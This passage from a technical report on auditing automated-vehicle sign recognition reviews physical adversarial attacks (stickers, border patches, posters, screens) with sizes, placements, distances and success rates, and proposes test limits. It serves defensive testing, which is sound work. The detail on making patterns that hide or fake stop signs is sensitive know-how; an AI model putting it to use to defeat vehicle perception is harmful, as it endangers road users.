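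On the assumed approach, the 95% rule allows eight missed frames out of 173. But Hawkins does not say whether the rule applies to each approach or to all frames together. If it applies to all frames together, a car could miss one sign in twenty in every frame and still pass, though an attacker needs the car to miss only one. The rule also sets no minimum distance below which frames stop counting. A camera with a 60-degree view loses sight of a sign three metres to the side of its path when the sign is about 5 metres ahead. At constant speed, the sign is then out of view for the last 6.5% of frames, more than the 5% the rule allows, so even a perfect detector would fail.

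The rule on false detections is harder to interpret. Where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this permits false detections in 99% of frames. Hawkins more likely means that the detector must report no sign in more than 99% of them. At 30 frames a second, that still allows a false detection about every three seconds.

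He then combines the three rules into one score, mean average precision, which falls with missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. The score must be at least 0.90 across four levels each of rain, fog and glare angle, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. Hawkins wants data for each viable combination and every class of sign. With 43 classes, the full grid would have 74,304 combinations, more than the 52,000 or so images in his data, and he fills some of the gaps with synthetic images. Most of the levels are words such as "low" and "high", which two laboratories could interpret differently. Obscuration has figures, 10% and 50%, but Hawkins does not specify what covers the sign or where.

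Some audit proposals include attackers. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, sets out 50 requirements drawn up for the BSI with staff from the car-parts supplier ZF and a TÜV testing company. Requirement 7 reads, "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error." The auditor must choose and justify the parameters, describe the procedure, and give a verdict.

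The team tried this on a sign classifier, with a pass mark of 90% accuracy. The classifier reached about 79% in simulated heavy rain and about 21% under projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.3, so it failed both times. Rain is a test condition and the attack is a threat, but Requirement 7 treats them alike, and an auditor who chose only rain would never test the classifier against an attack. If the 0.3 applies to each colour value, as it usually does with this method, the attacker could shift every value by up to about 77 of 255 levels. Alagarswamy and colleagues add that physical attacks are the larger threat and more important to test against. They also say a real audit would need experts to justify the pass mark and the worst case.

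*Tests and Audit Requirements* (Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues), the final report on testing from the French automated-vehicle project PRISSMA, describes how attackers optimise the position and size of a sticker. A tester could limit both quantities, but the report still defines robustness by a norm and ε. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) considers a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road. It rates the attack's feasibility as medium because the attacker "needs physical proximity", but it does not specify a distance or duration.

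The United Nations bodies that write vehicle regulations adopted a general document on AI in vehicles in June 2024. It recommends validating and assessing AI systems before deployment, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. In January 2025, the UN working party on automated vehicles had a more specific paper on its agenda, BSI's *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements in Automotive* (2025).

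## Area, placement and pattern of patches on traffic signs

A patch is the easiest physical attack to set limits for, because it stays in place and a tester can measure it with a ruler. Most studies give only its size, often as a share of the sign or of the image. A usable limit also has to specify the number of pieces, their position, and the colours and material of the print.

### Size, as a share and in centimetres

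Area fraction is the area of the patch divided by the area of the sign's face. The tester measures both areas on the sign. The patch area includes all separate pieces and any part printed in the sign's own colour.

A 22 cm square sticker, roughly three-quarters the area of an A4 sheet, covers 10% of a stop sign 762 mm (30 inches) wide. The share changes with the size of the sign.

| Width of stop sign | Area of face | Share covered by a 22 cm square | Square that covers 10% |
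|---|---|---|---|
| 610 mm (24 in) | 0.31 m² | 16% | 18 cm |
| 762 mm (30 in) | 0.48 m² | 10% | 22 cm |
| 914 mm (36 in) | 0.69 m² | 7% | 26 cm |
| 1,219 mm (48 in) | 1.23 m² | 4% | 35 cm |

Hingun and colleagues prefer to specify patches by absolute size because different types of sign vary so much in size. Under their assumed sign dimensions, their smallest patch, a 10-inch (25 cm) square, covers about 6% of a large rectangular sign and 23% of a small one. But a limit in centimetres alone allows a sticker that is trivial on a large motorway sign to hide the whole number on a small speed limit sign.

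Area fraction determines how much of the real sign is left for the detector to recognise. Absolute size determines how many pixels the pattern fills at a given distance, and what the attacker has to print, carry and attach. A requirement can limit both and apply whichever limit is reached first, for example 10% of the sign face or 0.05 square metres (invented figures).

### Pieces, placement and print

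Ten per cent of that 762 mm stop sign can be one 22 cm square, two 15 cm squares or a band 2 cm wide running all the way round the rim. These are very different attacks, so the limit has to say where the patch may go. There are four common cases:

- **Free:** the attacker may choose any position on the face, and the tester has to search for the worst one.
- **Fixed:** the requirement names the position.
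- **Border only:** the patch follows the rim and leaves the symbol or lettering uncovered.
- **Beside the sign:** the patch is on the pole, a wall or a second board.

Free placement of the patch on the sign is the most demanding test condition and the closest to what a person with a sticker can do. A fixed position is easier to test and repeat, but a carmaker could prepare for it.

A patch beside the sign covers none of its face and could be larger than the sign, so area fraction doesn't work for it. The tester needs the patch's absolute size and its distance from the sign. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, in *Breaking the Illusion*, tested a patch meant to suppress every detection in a scene from anywhere in the picture. In their indoor scene, it worked better when it was larger and closer to the object, and had no effect when its edge was more than about 400 pixels from the object's. The patch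 still worked when tilted up to 40 degrees about two axes, but lost its effect beyond 20 degrees about the third, apparently the one pointing at the camera. Sticking a patch on crooked may therefore weaken the test. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) also treats patches on a vehicle's roof and patches around the vehicle as separate configurations.

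Printers cannot reproduce every colour that a computer can calculate. Many attack programs therefore add a penalty, the non-printability score, for colours far from those a printer can produce. Others keep colours in the middle of the range. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a soft limit that keeps colour values between about 32 and 223 out of 255. Whichever method an attack uses, a tester needs to check the finished print. ΔE measures the difference between two colours as a single number that roughly follows what people see. Nobody notices a difference below 1, and a difference above 10 is obvious. A requirement could state the largest ΔE allowed between the print and its design.

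Published studies use anything from ordinary office paper to 160-gram coated paper and high-quality posters. The paper and its finish change the patch's glare and determine how much light from headlights it reflects at night, so the requirement should name the material.

### The original stickers

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues tested the best-known sticker design in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign 76 cm wide to make a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 1.5 and 12 metres away, and the classifier misread it as intended in all 15. They also filmed it from a moving car and checked every tenth frame, and the attack worked in 84.8% of those frames. Against a second classifier, similar stickers worked in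 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the frames.

Pattern and placement mattered even in this first study. Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering fooled the first classifier in only 10 of the 15 positions. The team noticed that the result also depended on where the stickers were on the sign, and looked for the areas where the classifier was most sensitive before placing them.

The team cropped the sign out of each image by hand, so these results are weak evidence about how a car would perform. With less careful cropping, the stickers produced the intended wrong answer 70% of the time on one classifier and 60% on the other. To address this gap, the same group tested the detector YOLO v2 in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). It failed to recognise the altered stop sign in over 85% of the frames of a laboratory video. Hingun and colleagues compare the size of the patches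 in that work to the largest in their own benchmark, which covers about 37% of a stop sign of the size they assume. A requirement limited to patches covering up to 10% of the sign would exclude an attack of that size.

Researchers still use the design. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), two printed bars covered about 19% of a real 35 mph sign. Four ordinary classifiers, each tested at four distances up to 4.6 metres, misclassified the sign in 10 of the 16 cases. Classifiers trained with the paper's own method misclassified it in four. This was a transfer attack, meaning the attacker had computed the bars on other models. Sixteen cases are too few to estimate a precise rate.

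### Why simulated patches overstate the danger

Printing patches and photographing signs is slow, so researchers often paste the patch into an image instead. Hingun and colleagues built REAP, a benchmark of photographed signs, partly to find out whether the simpler kinds of pasting give accurate results. Their software fits each patch to the sign's angle and lighting. For comparison, they ran an older kind of test, in which they rotated a drawn sign by up to 15 degrees and placed it at random on a street scene.

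The attacks on three detectors used full knowledge of each detector and one patch for each of 11 sign shapes. The table gives the attack success rate per image, here the share of signs detected without a patch that the detector missed or misclassified with one. The ranges run from the least to the most affected detector. The last column is for detectors trained on images with patches.

| Patch | Share of a 915 mm stop sign | Drawn signs | Photographed signs | Photographed signs, trained detectors |
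|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 in | 9% | 57–89% | 28–39% | 0–13% |
| 10 × 20 in | 19% | 73–91% | 38–56% | 0–35% |
| Two of 10 × 20 in | 37% | 96–100% | 82–86% | 4–64% |

Tests on drawn signs exaggerate the danger at every size. Scaling the results down would not correct for this, because the signs that are most vulnerable also differ between the two tests, and Hingun and colleagues found no clear relationship between the two sets of results. A laboratory therefore could not use a simple simulation to choose which sign to print first.

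Much of the gap comes from lighting. When the team left out the lighting adjustment, so that patches kept their full computed brightness, attack success rose by 23 percentage points on one detector and 14 on another. The angle adjustment had less effect. Better simulation may not close the gap. Schack and colleagues lit a room with coloured light and then tried to reproduce its effect digitally. Their patch cut the detector's mean average precision to 0.14 in the digital version but only to 0.40 in the room.

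The table shows that the benchmark's main finding, that patches fail on most signs, holds for the smallest patch, but the larger ones did better. The middle one succeeded on more than half of the photographed signs against two of the three ordinary detectors, and the largest succeeded on more than 80% against all three. The rates were lower when the team sorted the signs into 100 classes instead of 11. If a requirement specified a patch covering 37% of the sign instead of 9%, a car could go from passing easily to failing almost every time.

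REAP has limits as a model for a vehicle test. It is a simulation, and its attacker is fairly weak because one patch has to work on every sign of a class. When Hingun and colleagues computed a new patch for each sign, the attack's success rate rose from 5% to 16% against one trained detector and from 18% to 28% against another. The trained version of the third detector, DINO, missed 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 1.8% with the smallest patch. They suspect that it had overfitted to some of the patches. A car with the same fault would do well in a test that used only patterns it had seen in training.

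*AdvScene* (2026) is a compromise between pasting patches into images digitally and printing them. It keeps one patch fixed in a digital reconstruction of a real place and varies the view. This is closer to road conditions, where the attacker cannot reprint the sticker as the car approaches. The method could help a laboratory choose which patches to print.

### Patches confined to the border

Ji and colleagues confined their patch to a ring along the edge of the sign, arguing that drivers look at the number or symbol in the middle. The ring was 4% as wide as the shorter side of the image and covered less than 10% of the pixels on average. In digital tests on 265 images of Chinese signs, the best success rates against four classifiers were between 80% and 92%. Wider rings worked better than narrower ones.

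The area figure is a share of the image, which includes background. On a 762 mm stop sign, a band around the edge 4% as wide as the sign would be 3 cm wide and cover about 15% of the face. The same patch could meet a limit of 10% of the image but exceed a limit of 10% of the sign.

For the physical test, the team printed whole images, sign and ring together, on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. The attack worked on 78.3% of photographs against the classifier it was computed on, and on 43% to 52% against the other three. The second range probably overstates how well the attack transfers, because the team printed the samples that had transferred best. A sign on A4 paper is at most 21 cm wide, and at 1.5 metres it looks as large as a full-size stop sign at about 5 metres. A car has to recognise the sign from much further away. At 40 metres, the 3 cm band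 would be one or two pixels wide in the camera assumed earlier.

Border patches are still worth listing separately in a requirement, because a tester who searches only with square patches would never try them, and a rule against covering the lettering would not exclude them.

### When a plain sticker works as well

All the patches described so far carry a computed pattern, but they also hide part of the sign, as a plain piece of paper would. When a car misses a patched sign, the cause may therefore be the covered area rather than the pattern.

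Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, used only black or white rectangular stickers. They varied the stickers' width and height from 5% to 50% of the sign's and searched for one position that worked on stop, yield and merge signs. A single black sticker at the best position made the classifier classify all three as pedestrian crossings. A white sticker never made the classifier misclassify the yield sign.

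Their size tables give the average confidence of the wrong answers, apparently counting a correctly read sign as zero. An average of 32% can therefore mean that one sign out of three was misread with 96% confidence. An average above 66.7% is possible only if all three were misread. The smallest black sticker to reach that level measured 25% by 50% of the sign, or about 15% of a stop sign's face. Smaller stickers may also have caused all three signs to be misread. The evidence is thin, since it comes from three Street View images, one small classifier and stickers added digitally.

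*Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D’Urso, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct comparison, using patches mounted on a printed stop sign in front of a model car with its own camera and detector. The experiment covered all 225 combinations of five patches (plain white, plain black and three computed patterns), three sizes, three placements and five distances from 0.30 to 0.90 metres. For each combination, the car stood still for 15 seconds while the team recorded the detector's confidence that a stop sign was present. Without a patch, average confidence was between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on distance.

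The table shows the change in confidence, averaged over the three placements, for the more effective of the two plain squares and the most effective of the three computed patterns.

| Patch size | Plain, 0.30 m | Computed, 0.30 m | Plain, 0.60 m | Computed, 0.60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.00 | −0.22 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Medium | −0.20 | −0.34 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Large | −0.27 | −0.36 | −0.15 | −0.11 |

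At the shortest distance, a plain square the size of the small patch had no effect, so the small patch's effect came entirely from its pattern. The plain square achieved nearly 60% of the computed pattern's effect at the medium size and 75% at the large size, so covering the sign accounts for more of the effect as the patch grows. At 0.60 and 0.90 metres, the best plain square did at least as well as the best computed pattern at every size, though most of these effects were small.

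The experiment has weaknesses. D'Urso and colleagues computed the patterns on a larger version of the car's detector, so the patterns may be weaker than ones computed on the car's own detector. They reported the detector's confidence rather than how often it missed signs, and average confidence was still about 0.42 after the largest drop. They also gave patch sizes as shares of the camera image at 0.30 metres (6.3%, 10.7% and 14.2%), so a laboratory with a different camera could not reproduce the patches. Giving the sizes in centimetres would have avoided this.

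### Blank patches as a control

A vehicle test should include a blank patch with the same outline, area, position and material as the computed one. Testing the clean sign, as Eykholt and colleagues did, only rules out that the car misreads the sign even without a patch. It does not show that the pattern matters. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) uses a blank black screen and a patch of random noise as baselines. The noise patch separates the effect of a computed pattern from that of any busy pattern.

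The tester needs blank patches in both black and white, since the white sticker failed on a sign where the black one worked, and in several sizes. Testing only the largest patch makes sense when the attacker can leave part of it in the sign's own colours. That isn't possible with a plain white square, and in Etim and Szefer's tables the largest white stickers scored lower than medium ones. The tester should also search separately for the blank patch's most harmful position, because it may differ from the best position for a computed pattern.

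When a car misses a patched stop sign, the carmaker's response should depend on whether the patch's computed pattern or the area it covers caused the failure. Training on computed patterns may help with a small patch, but it cannot restore letters that a large patch covers, so the car then needs another source of information, such as a map. The cause also changes the risk rating. Failures with plain stickers are more urgent because anyone with black tape can cause them, while a computed patch takes knowledge of the model or a transfer attack that happens to work.

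A laboratory can also use the control to help set the area limit, by enlarging the blank patch until the car no longer meets the required success rate. Beyond that area, a requirement to resist computed patterns is in effect a requirement to recognise covered signs, and the carmaker should state and test it as one. Carmakers already need such a requirement for snow, branches and dirt. An occlusion test is also cheaper, because it requires no access to the detector and any laboratory can cut the same rectangles.

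Nobody has published this crossover point for a production car. The small-vehicle results and Etim and Szefer's tables make a value well below half of the sign plausible, but neither source is good enough to derive a number from.

### Whole-sign posters

Eykholt and colleagues also covered the entire stop sign with a poster of a slightly altered stop sign, and the classifier misread it in every photograph and every frame. The area fraction is 100%, so any limit on area would exclude this attack. But the poster changes the look of the sign less than their black and white stickers do, so it would be odd to test the stickers and exclude the poster.

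For posters, colour is a better limit than area. The tester can measure how far the printed face departs from the regulation colours at each point and set a maximum ΔE, with no limit on area. Hingun and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, a large patch with a cap on the change to each pixel. Measuring the cap on the print avoids the problems that pixel norms have with distance and light. Without a cap on colour, a whole-sign poster can replace the sign entirely. A poster showing plain red or a different sign would then succeed without any computation, because no detector could recover the original sign.

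### Signs that appear in advertisements

An appearing attack may involve no real sign, so patch area can't always be given as a fraction of sign area. In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) altered logos and blank round signs so that a recognition system would classify them as traffic signs. They mounted 30-inch posters on a pole and drove towards them at about 10 mph. Among the frames in which the system detected something, it classified the altered logo as the intended traffic sign in 56.6% and the altered blank sign in 95.2%. The rates over all frames would be lower.

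In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) fooled a commercial device, the Mobileye 630 PRO, without computing a pattern. The device is an add-on camera that displays speed limits and warns the driver, but does not steer or brake. The team changed a 35 to a 30 in a lottery advertisement that showed winning numbers in circles, printed it and attached it to the back of a car. A second car with the device followed in a closed car park, and the device reported a 30 km/h limit. It also reported a 50 km/h limit from an unaltered number in the same advertisement. In separate tests, it accepted projected signs in the wrong colours and signs projected onto the leaves of a tree.

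The result with the unchanged 50 shows that the weakness does not depend on an attacker. A lottery poster on a bus could have the same effect. Part of the remedy is therefore an ordinary requirement that limits false detections, tested with real advertisements. An attacker adds only the ability to choose the number and its position.

For patterns that are not on a real sign, absolute size can replace area fraction. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) tested a pattern in the driving simulator CARLA that made the car stop when it replaced the face of a stop sign, but not when it was on a pedestrian's T-shirt. It worked again when the pedestrian was enlarged until the pattern was as big as a standard stop sign. Results from one simulated system are not enough to set a minimum size. A smaller pattern close to the car can also fill as many pixels as a full-size sign farther away, so a requirement should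 state the false sign's diameter together with its distance from the car, its height above the road and its distance from the lane. The range of diameters could start at the size of a number on a bus advertisement and end at the size of the largest real sign of that type.

The carmaker also has to decide which fake or misleading signs to test. A human driver would stop for a perfect copy of a stop sign at the right size and in the usual place. A car that stops there has perceived the scene correctly, and the forged sign is a matter for the road authority. A speed limit in a lottery advertisement on a moving vehicle belongs in the test, because the car can use the colours, the surroundings and the vehicle carrying it to tell that it isn't a real sign.

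## Viewing distance, angle and vehicle motion

As a car approaches a printed patch, the patch's image in the camera grows, moves towards the edge of the picture and, at short range, blurs. A requirement has to set the distance, angle and speed for patch tests, because a patch may hide a sign at 40 metres but have no effect at 15 metres, where the car no longer has room to stop.

### How large a sign appears in the image

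In the pinhole model of a camera, light from each point in the scene travels in a straight line through one small hole to the image sensor. The width of a sign in the image, in pixels, is then

$$s = \frac{f\,W\cos\theta}{D}$$

Here *W* is the width of the sign, *D* is its distance along the camera's axis, and θ is the angle between the face of the sign and the image sensor. The focal length *f* is in pixels. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses the same relation without the cosine.

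The camera assumed earlier has 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view, so *f* is 960 / tan 30°, or about 1,663 pixels. At 50 metres the 762 mm stop sign is 1,663 × 0.762 / 50 ≈ 25 pixels wide. Turning the sign by 30 degrees reduces this width by 13%, and turning it by 60 degrees halves it.

Motion adds blur, because the car keeps moving while the sensor collects light. If the car travels at speed *v* during an exposure of *t* seconds, a sign *X* metres to the side of the camera's path shifts in the image by about

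$$b = \frac{f\,X\,v\,t}{D^2}$$

The table gives the values for a car at 50 km/h, a sign 4 metres to the side and an assumed exposure of 10 milliseconds, during which the car moves 14 cm.

| Distance | Width of sign | Width of 22 cm sticker | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 25 pixels | 7 pixels | 0.4 pixels |
| 32 m | 40 pixels | 11 pixels | 0.9 pixels |
| 20 m | 63 pixels | 18 pixels | 2.3 pixels |
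| 10 m | 127 pixels | 37 pixels | 9.2 pixels |

Forward motion blurs the sticker very little until the car is close, so in daylight a tester can't rely on speed to obscure the pattern. Turning has a larger effect at long range. A car turning at 10 degrees a second shifts the whole image by about 3 pixels in 10 milliseconds, whatever the distance. Both kinds of blur increase in proportion to exposure time, which is longer at night, so the tester has to record exposure time as well as speed.

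Laboratories usually vary the angle by moving the camera around the sign. On a straight road the angle changes much less. A sign 4 metres to the side lies about 5 degrees off the direction of travel at 50 metres and 22 degrees off it at 10 metres. At about 7 metres it reaches 30 degrees and leaves the picture. A sign that faces straight down the road stays parallel to the sensor, so it is not foreshortened in the pinhole model. Tests at 45 or 60 degrees are therefore relevant to bends, junctions, twisted poles and sideways-facing cameras. A requirement that includes these angles should specify which case it covers.

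### The distances that matter

A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at a comfortable 3 m/s² needs *v*²/(2*a*) = 13.9²/6 ≈ 32 metres to stop. If the software and brakes take half a second to respond (an assumed figure), the car covers another 7 metres first, so it has to detect the sign while it is still about 39 metres away. The range runs from there to the distance at which the car first detects an unaltered sign, for example 80 metres.

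Success in a hiding attack should count only between 39 and 80 metres from the sign. Beyond 80 metres, the car would not have detected a clean sign either. Inside 39 metres, the car either is already braking for the sign or can no longer stop comfortably. Harder braking moves the near limit closer, to about 23 metres at 6 m/s². The requirement should state the assumed deceleration, or a carmaker could pass by relying on emergency stops.

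An appearing attack has a different near limit, the distance at which the false sign leaves the camera's view, because a false stop sign that the car first detects at 10 metres can still make it brake hard in traffic.

Wang and colleagues call the range for hiding attacks the "system-critical range", and their measurements show how much the choice of range changes the results. They printed stop signs carrying published attacks and filmed them with a phone in nine distance bands from 45 metres down to 4. Their copy of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers had an average per-frame success rate of 71.2% against the detector YOLO v2. That average includes five bands beyond 20 metres, where the stickers scored almost 100% but the detector found no clean signs either. In the four nearer bands, the detector missed the stickered sign in about 35% of frames and the clean one in about 24%. Between 10 and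 20 metres, it found the stickered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

Eykholt and colleagues had avoided this error in their experiments by counting only the views in which the classifier identified the clean sign correctly. A requirement should use the same rule.

### The dispute over changing views

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car's motion toward an object protects the car from adversarial patterns. Because the camera's resolution is fixed, a pattern reaches the detector at a different scale in each frame, so they expected it to work only over a narrow range of distances. A majority vote over recent frames would override the few in which the pattern worked.

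In one study, researchers printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those altered by one of their three methods. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. The researchers also drove towards larger printed signs with a webcam on the windscreen, recording two frames a second. The altered signs rarely caused errors, though in one case the detector classified a sign as a sports ball in two frames.

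This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the title. At 1.5 metres the detector missed most of the clean signs, so there were few detections left for the attack to prevent. The photographs also correspond to full-size signs only about 2 and 5 metres away, much less than the braking distance. The team computed one set of patterns against a separate classifier, and the signs carrying them became more effective with distance. YOLO found these signs 70% as often as the clean ones at 0.5 metres, but only 23% as often at 1.5 metres. Most importantly, the team computed each pattern for a single picture and did not try to make it work from other views.

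Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, did try. Their method, expectation over transformation, searches for one pattern that works across many views:

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\right]$$

Here *x* is the original surface, *x′* is the altered one and *y* is the wrong answer the attacker wants. *T* is a collection of possible views, and *t* is one view drawn from it, with its own rotation, distance and lighting. The first term rewards patterns that produce the wrong answer, and the second penalises patterns that look very different from the original, with λ setting the size of the penalty. At each step the program draws a batch of random views and makes the small change to the pattern that helps most on average across them.

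The team 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern computed in this way and photographed it 100 times from many sides. A standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82% of the photographs, another wrong class in 16% and a turtle in 2%.

The 3D-printed turtle made by Athalye and colleagues is better evidence that an attack can survive changes in angle than changes in distance. They optimised its pattern for every orientation, but only for camera distances from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2. A sign's image grows fivefold as a vehicle approaches from 50 to 10 metres. They report that covering a wider range of views generally requires a more visible pattern, and they give no guarantee for views outside that range. They attacked a classifier, not a detector.

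In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos of Eykholt and colleagues' altered stop signs. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues attributed the original study's different result to its cropping. Cutting the sign out of the frame and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and angle before the classifier receives the image, which is a good reason not to use cropped signs as evidence about distance.

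They also wrote that there was no evidence of a pattern that could fool a detector on a real object, but they produced one within two months. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) computed patterns over frames from 12 videos of approaches to stop signs, printed them to cover the whole sign and filmed them from a passing car. Only the most heavily altered of the three designs worked well on a real sign. The table sums their counts for that design and gives the share of frames in which Faster R-CNN found the sign.

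| Sign | Far | Medium | Near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 20 inches wide | 56% | 78% | 91% |
| Altered, 30 inches wide | 16% | 16% | 81% |

The attack is strong at a distance but weak up close. The altered sign was also larger, so the comparison probably understates the attack's strength. The study labels the distances only as far, medium and near, so a tester can't tell which frames come before the last point at which the vehicle could brake in time. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign worked only occasionally, but in 2018 *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* reported stickers that hid a stop sign from a detector at various distances and angles.

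The braking calculation weakens the original argument further. The view changes a great deal over the whole approach, but between 80 and 39 metres the assumed sign only grows from 16 to 32 pixels and its direction changes from about 3 to 6 degrees. A pattern that still works when the sign doubles in size would be enough against a car that brakes gently. Low resolution limits the attacker in this range, because the 22 cm sticker is only 5 to 9 pixels wide and the camera can't resolve anything finer than a few coarse blocks.

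### Measurements over distance, angle and speed

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, tested hiding and appearing attacks over a wider range, filming signs with two phones from 5 to 25 metres away, at 0, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, on a sunny and a cloudy day. For the hiding attack, stickers covered 20% to 25% of a real stop sign. The success rate per frame against YOLO v3 averaged 89% at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres. It was higher at 60 degrees (83%) than head-on (60%), even though the detector found clean signs nearly as well from the side as head-on.

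The appearing attack, which used a 60 cm poster, showed the opposite trend. On the cloudy day, it succeeded in over 98% of frames between 5 and 10 metres at every angle. On the sunny day, it weakened rapidly beyond 15 metres. The poster nested a smaller pattern for short range inside a larger one for long range. An attacker can use this design to cover more of the approach without one pattern having to work at every scale.

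A laboratory with limited time should therefore start tests of hiding attacks at the far end of the critical range and tests of appearing attacks at the near end. Angles are harder to rank. In Eykholt and colleagues' tests on their second classifier, it classified a stickered stop sign 3 metres away as a speed limit sign at 0 and 30 degrees, but classified it correctly at 15 degrees. A tester who tried only 0 and 30 degrees would have concluded that the attack also worked at the angles between them.

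Published maximum distances and angles may not have been tested together. The same experiments went up to 12 metres and 60 degrees, but the team photographed the signs at 45 and 60 degrees only from 1.5 metres, and beyond 6 metres only head-on.

The drive-by test of Eykholt and colleagues started about 76 metres from the sign, on a straight track at up to 20 mph. The sticker attack succeeded in 84.8% of frames, but this average doesn't show where along the road it failed. At a steady speed, the other 15% of frames would cover about 12 metres. If the attack failed over the 12 metres just before the last braking point, the car might stop in time, but if it failed only in the final 12 metres, the car would recognise the sign too late. Drive-by results should therefore include a success rate for each distance band.

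Wang and colleagues measured how often a detector found each printed sign in each distance band, then fed those rates into a driving simulator, which randomly deleted detections to match them. The simulated car had a complete system for tracking, planning and braking. At 25, 30 and 35 mph, none of the published attacks made it run a stop sign, although several had high success rates per frame.

The team then computed new stickers for the critical range only. They also weighted the sign sizes by how often a camera records them, since a car at constant speed records many more frames far from the sign than close to it. One new sticker, aimed at YOLO v5, never made the car run the stop sign at 25 mph, but did so in 80% of runs at 30 mph and in all of them at 35 mph. A faster car has to detect the sign from farther away, where the sticker works better. Speed therefore matters mainly because it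 changes the last point at which the car can brake in time, and a test at low speed can miss an attack that works at the legal limit.

Braking strength has a similar effect. In the same simulator at 35 mph, an older sticker never worked when the car could brake at 6 m/s². At 3.4 m/s², it worked in 20% of runs with one setting of the tracker and in 50% with another.

These results come from ten runs per setting and older detectors. Random deletion also treats every frame as independent, while real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, which could raise or lower the failure rate depending on how the car combines frames. The relation between speed and distance doesn't depend on these details, and it suggests one reason for caution about the production-car tests at 5 mph described earlier. At that speed a car can stop within a metre even at 3 m/s², so it can use the closest frames, in which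 a sign is hardest to hide.

Testers should search for a pattern that works over the critical range for the speed under test. In the simulations, Wang and colleagues computed one sticker for signs between 30 and 100 pixels wide and another for signs between 30 and 416 pixels wide. The first had an average success rate per frame of 70.5% and the second 51.9%. Between 5 and 20 metres, the second worked in at most about 6% of frames. A laboratory that searches for a single pattern that works from 80 metres to 4 will probably get a weak one, and the car will pass too easily.

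An attacker with a screen can change the pattern as the view changes, which avoids the compromise of using one pattern for the whole approach. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues attached flat screens to a car and changed the pattern according to the camera's position. YOLO v2 failed to detect the car in up to 90% of video frames over a wide range of angles. The experimenters switched the patterns by hand, and a real attacker would need a way to track the approaching camera. If the threat envelope includes screens or projectors, the tester should compute a separate pattern for each part of the approach.

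### Pixels on target

A sign's width in pixels depends on the camera as well as the distance. With the assumed camera, which spreads 1,920 pixels over 60 degrees, the stop sign at 50 metres is 25 pixels wide. It would be 8 pixels wide if the same pixels covered 120 degrees, and 51 if the camera had 3,840 pixels over 60 degrees. A result measured at 25 metres with a phone therefore has to be converted before it can be applied to a car's camera.

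The relevant size is the sign's size in the image the detector receives, after any scaling. Some versions of YOLO shrink the frame to 448 pixels across, which would leave the 25-pixel sign less than 6 pixels wide. Lu and colleagues found that YOLO performed better on higher-resolution copies of the same sign videos.

Pixels on target, the width of the sign in the detector's input image, gives these experiments a common unit. The tester should also report the patch's width in pixels. This unit makes the model-car tests at 0.30 to 0.90 metres comparable with road tests, and helps readers interpret studies with small prints more accurately. For example, Ji and colleagues claim that their border patches work across varying distances and angles. But at the farthest distance they tried, their A4 signs would still be up to 230 pixels wide in the assumed camera, about seven times as wide as a full-size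 stop sign at the last braking point.

Pixels on target is a better unit for reporting than for setting the limit. If a requirement started the test when the sign was 25 pixels wide, a car with the 120-degree camera would not have to recognise the sign until it was 17 metres away, too late to stop from 50 km/h. A poorer camera would make the test easier by shortening that distance. The requirement should therefore set the range in metres, calculated from speed and braking, and have the laboratory report the pixels on target at both ends of that range.

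Two views with the same pixel count can still differ. Haze, a soft lens or image compression may degrade the image of a distant sign, but haze has much less effect on a small print held close to the camera. Bench tests with small prints can help a laboratory choose patterns, but the laboratory should confirm the result with a full-size sign at the real distance.

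## How much of the approach an attack must control

A car's speed and braking distance determine the stretch of road on which an attack matters. How much of that stretch the attack must cover depends on whether it hides a sign or imitates one. A sticker that hides a stop sign at 60 metres but fails at 50 may achieve nothing, while a poster may make a car brake even if it passes for a stop sign only at 60 metres.

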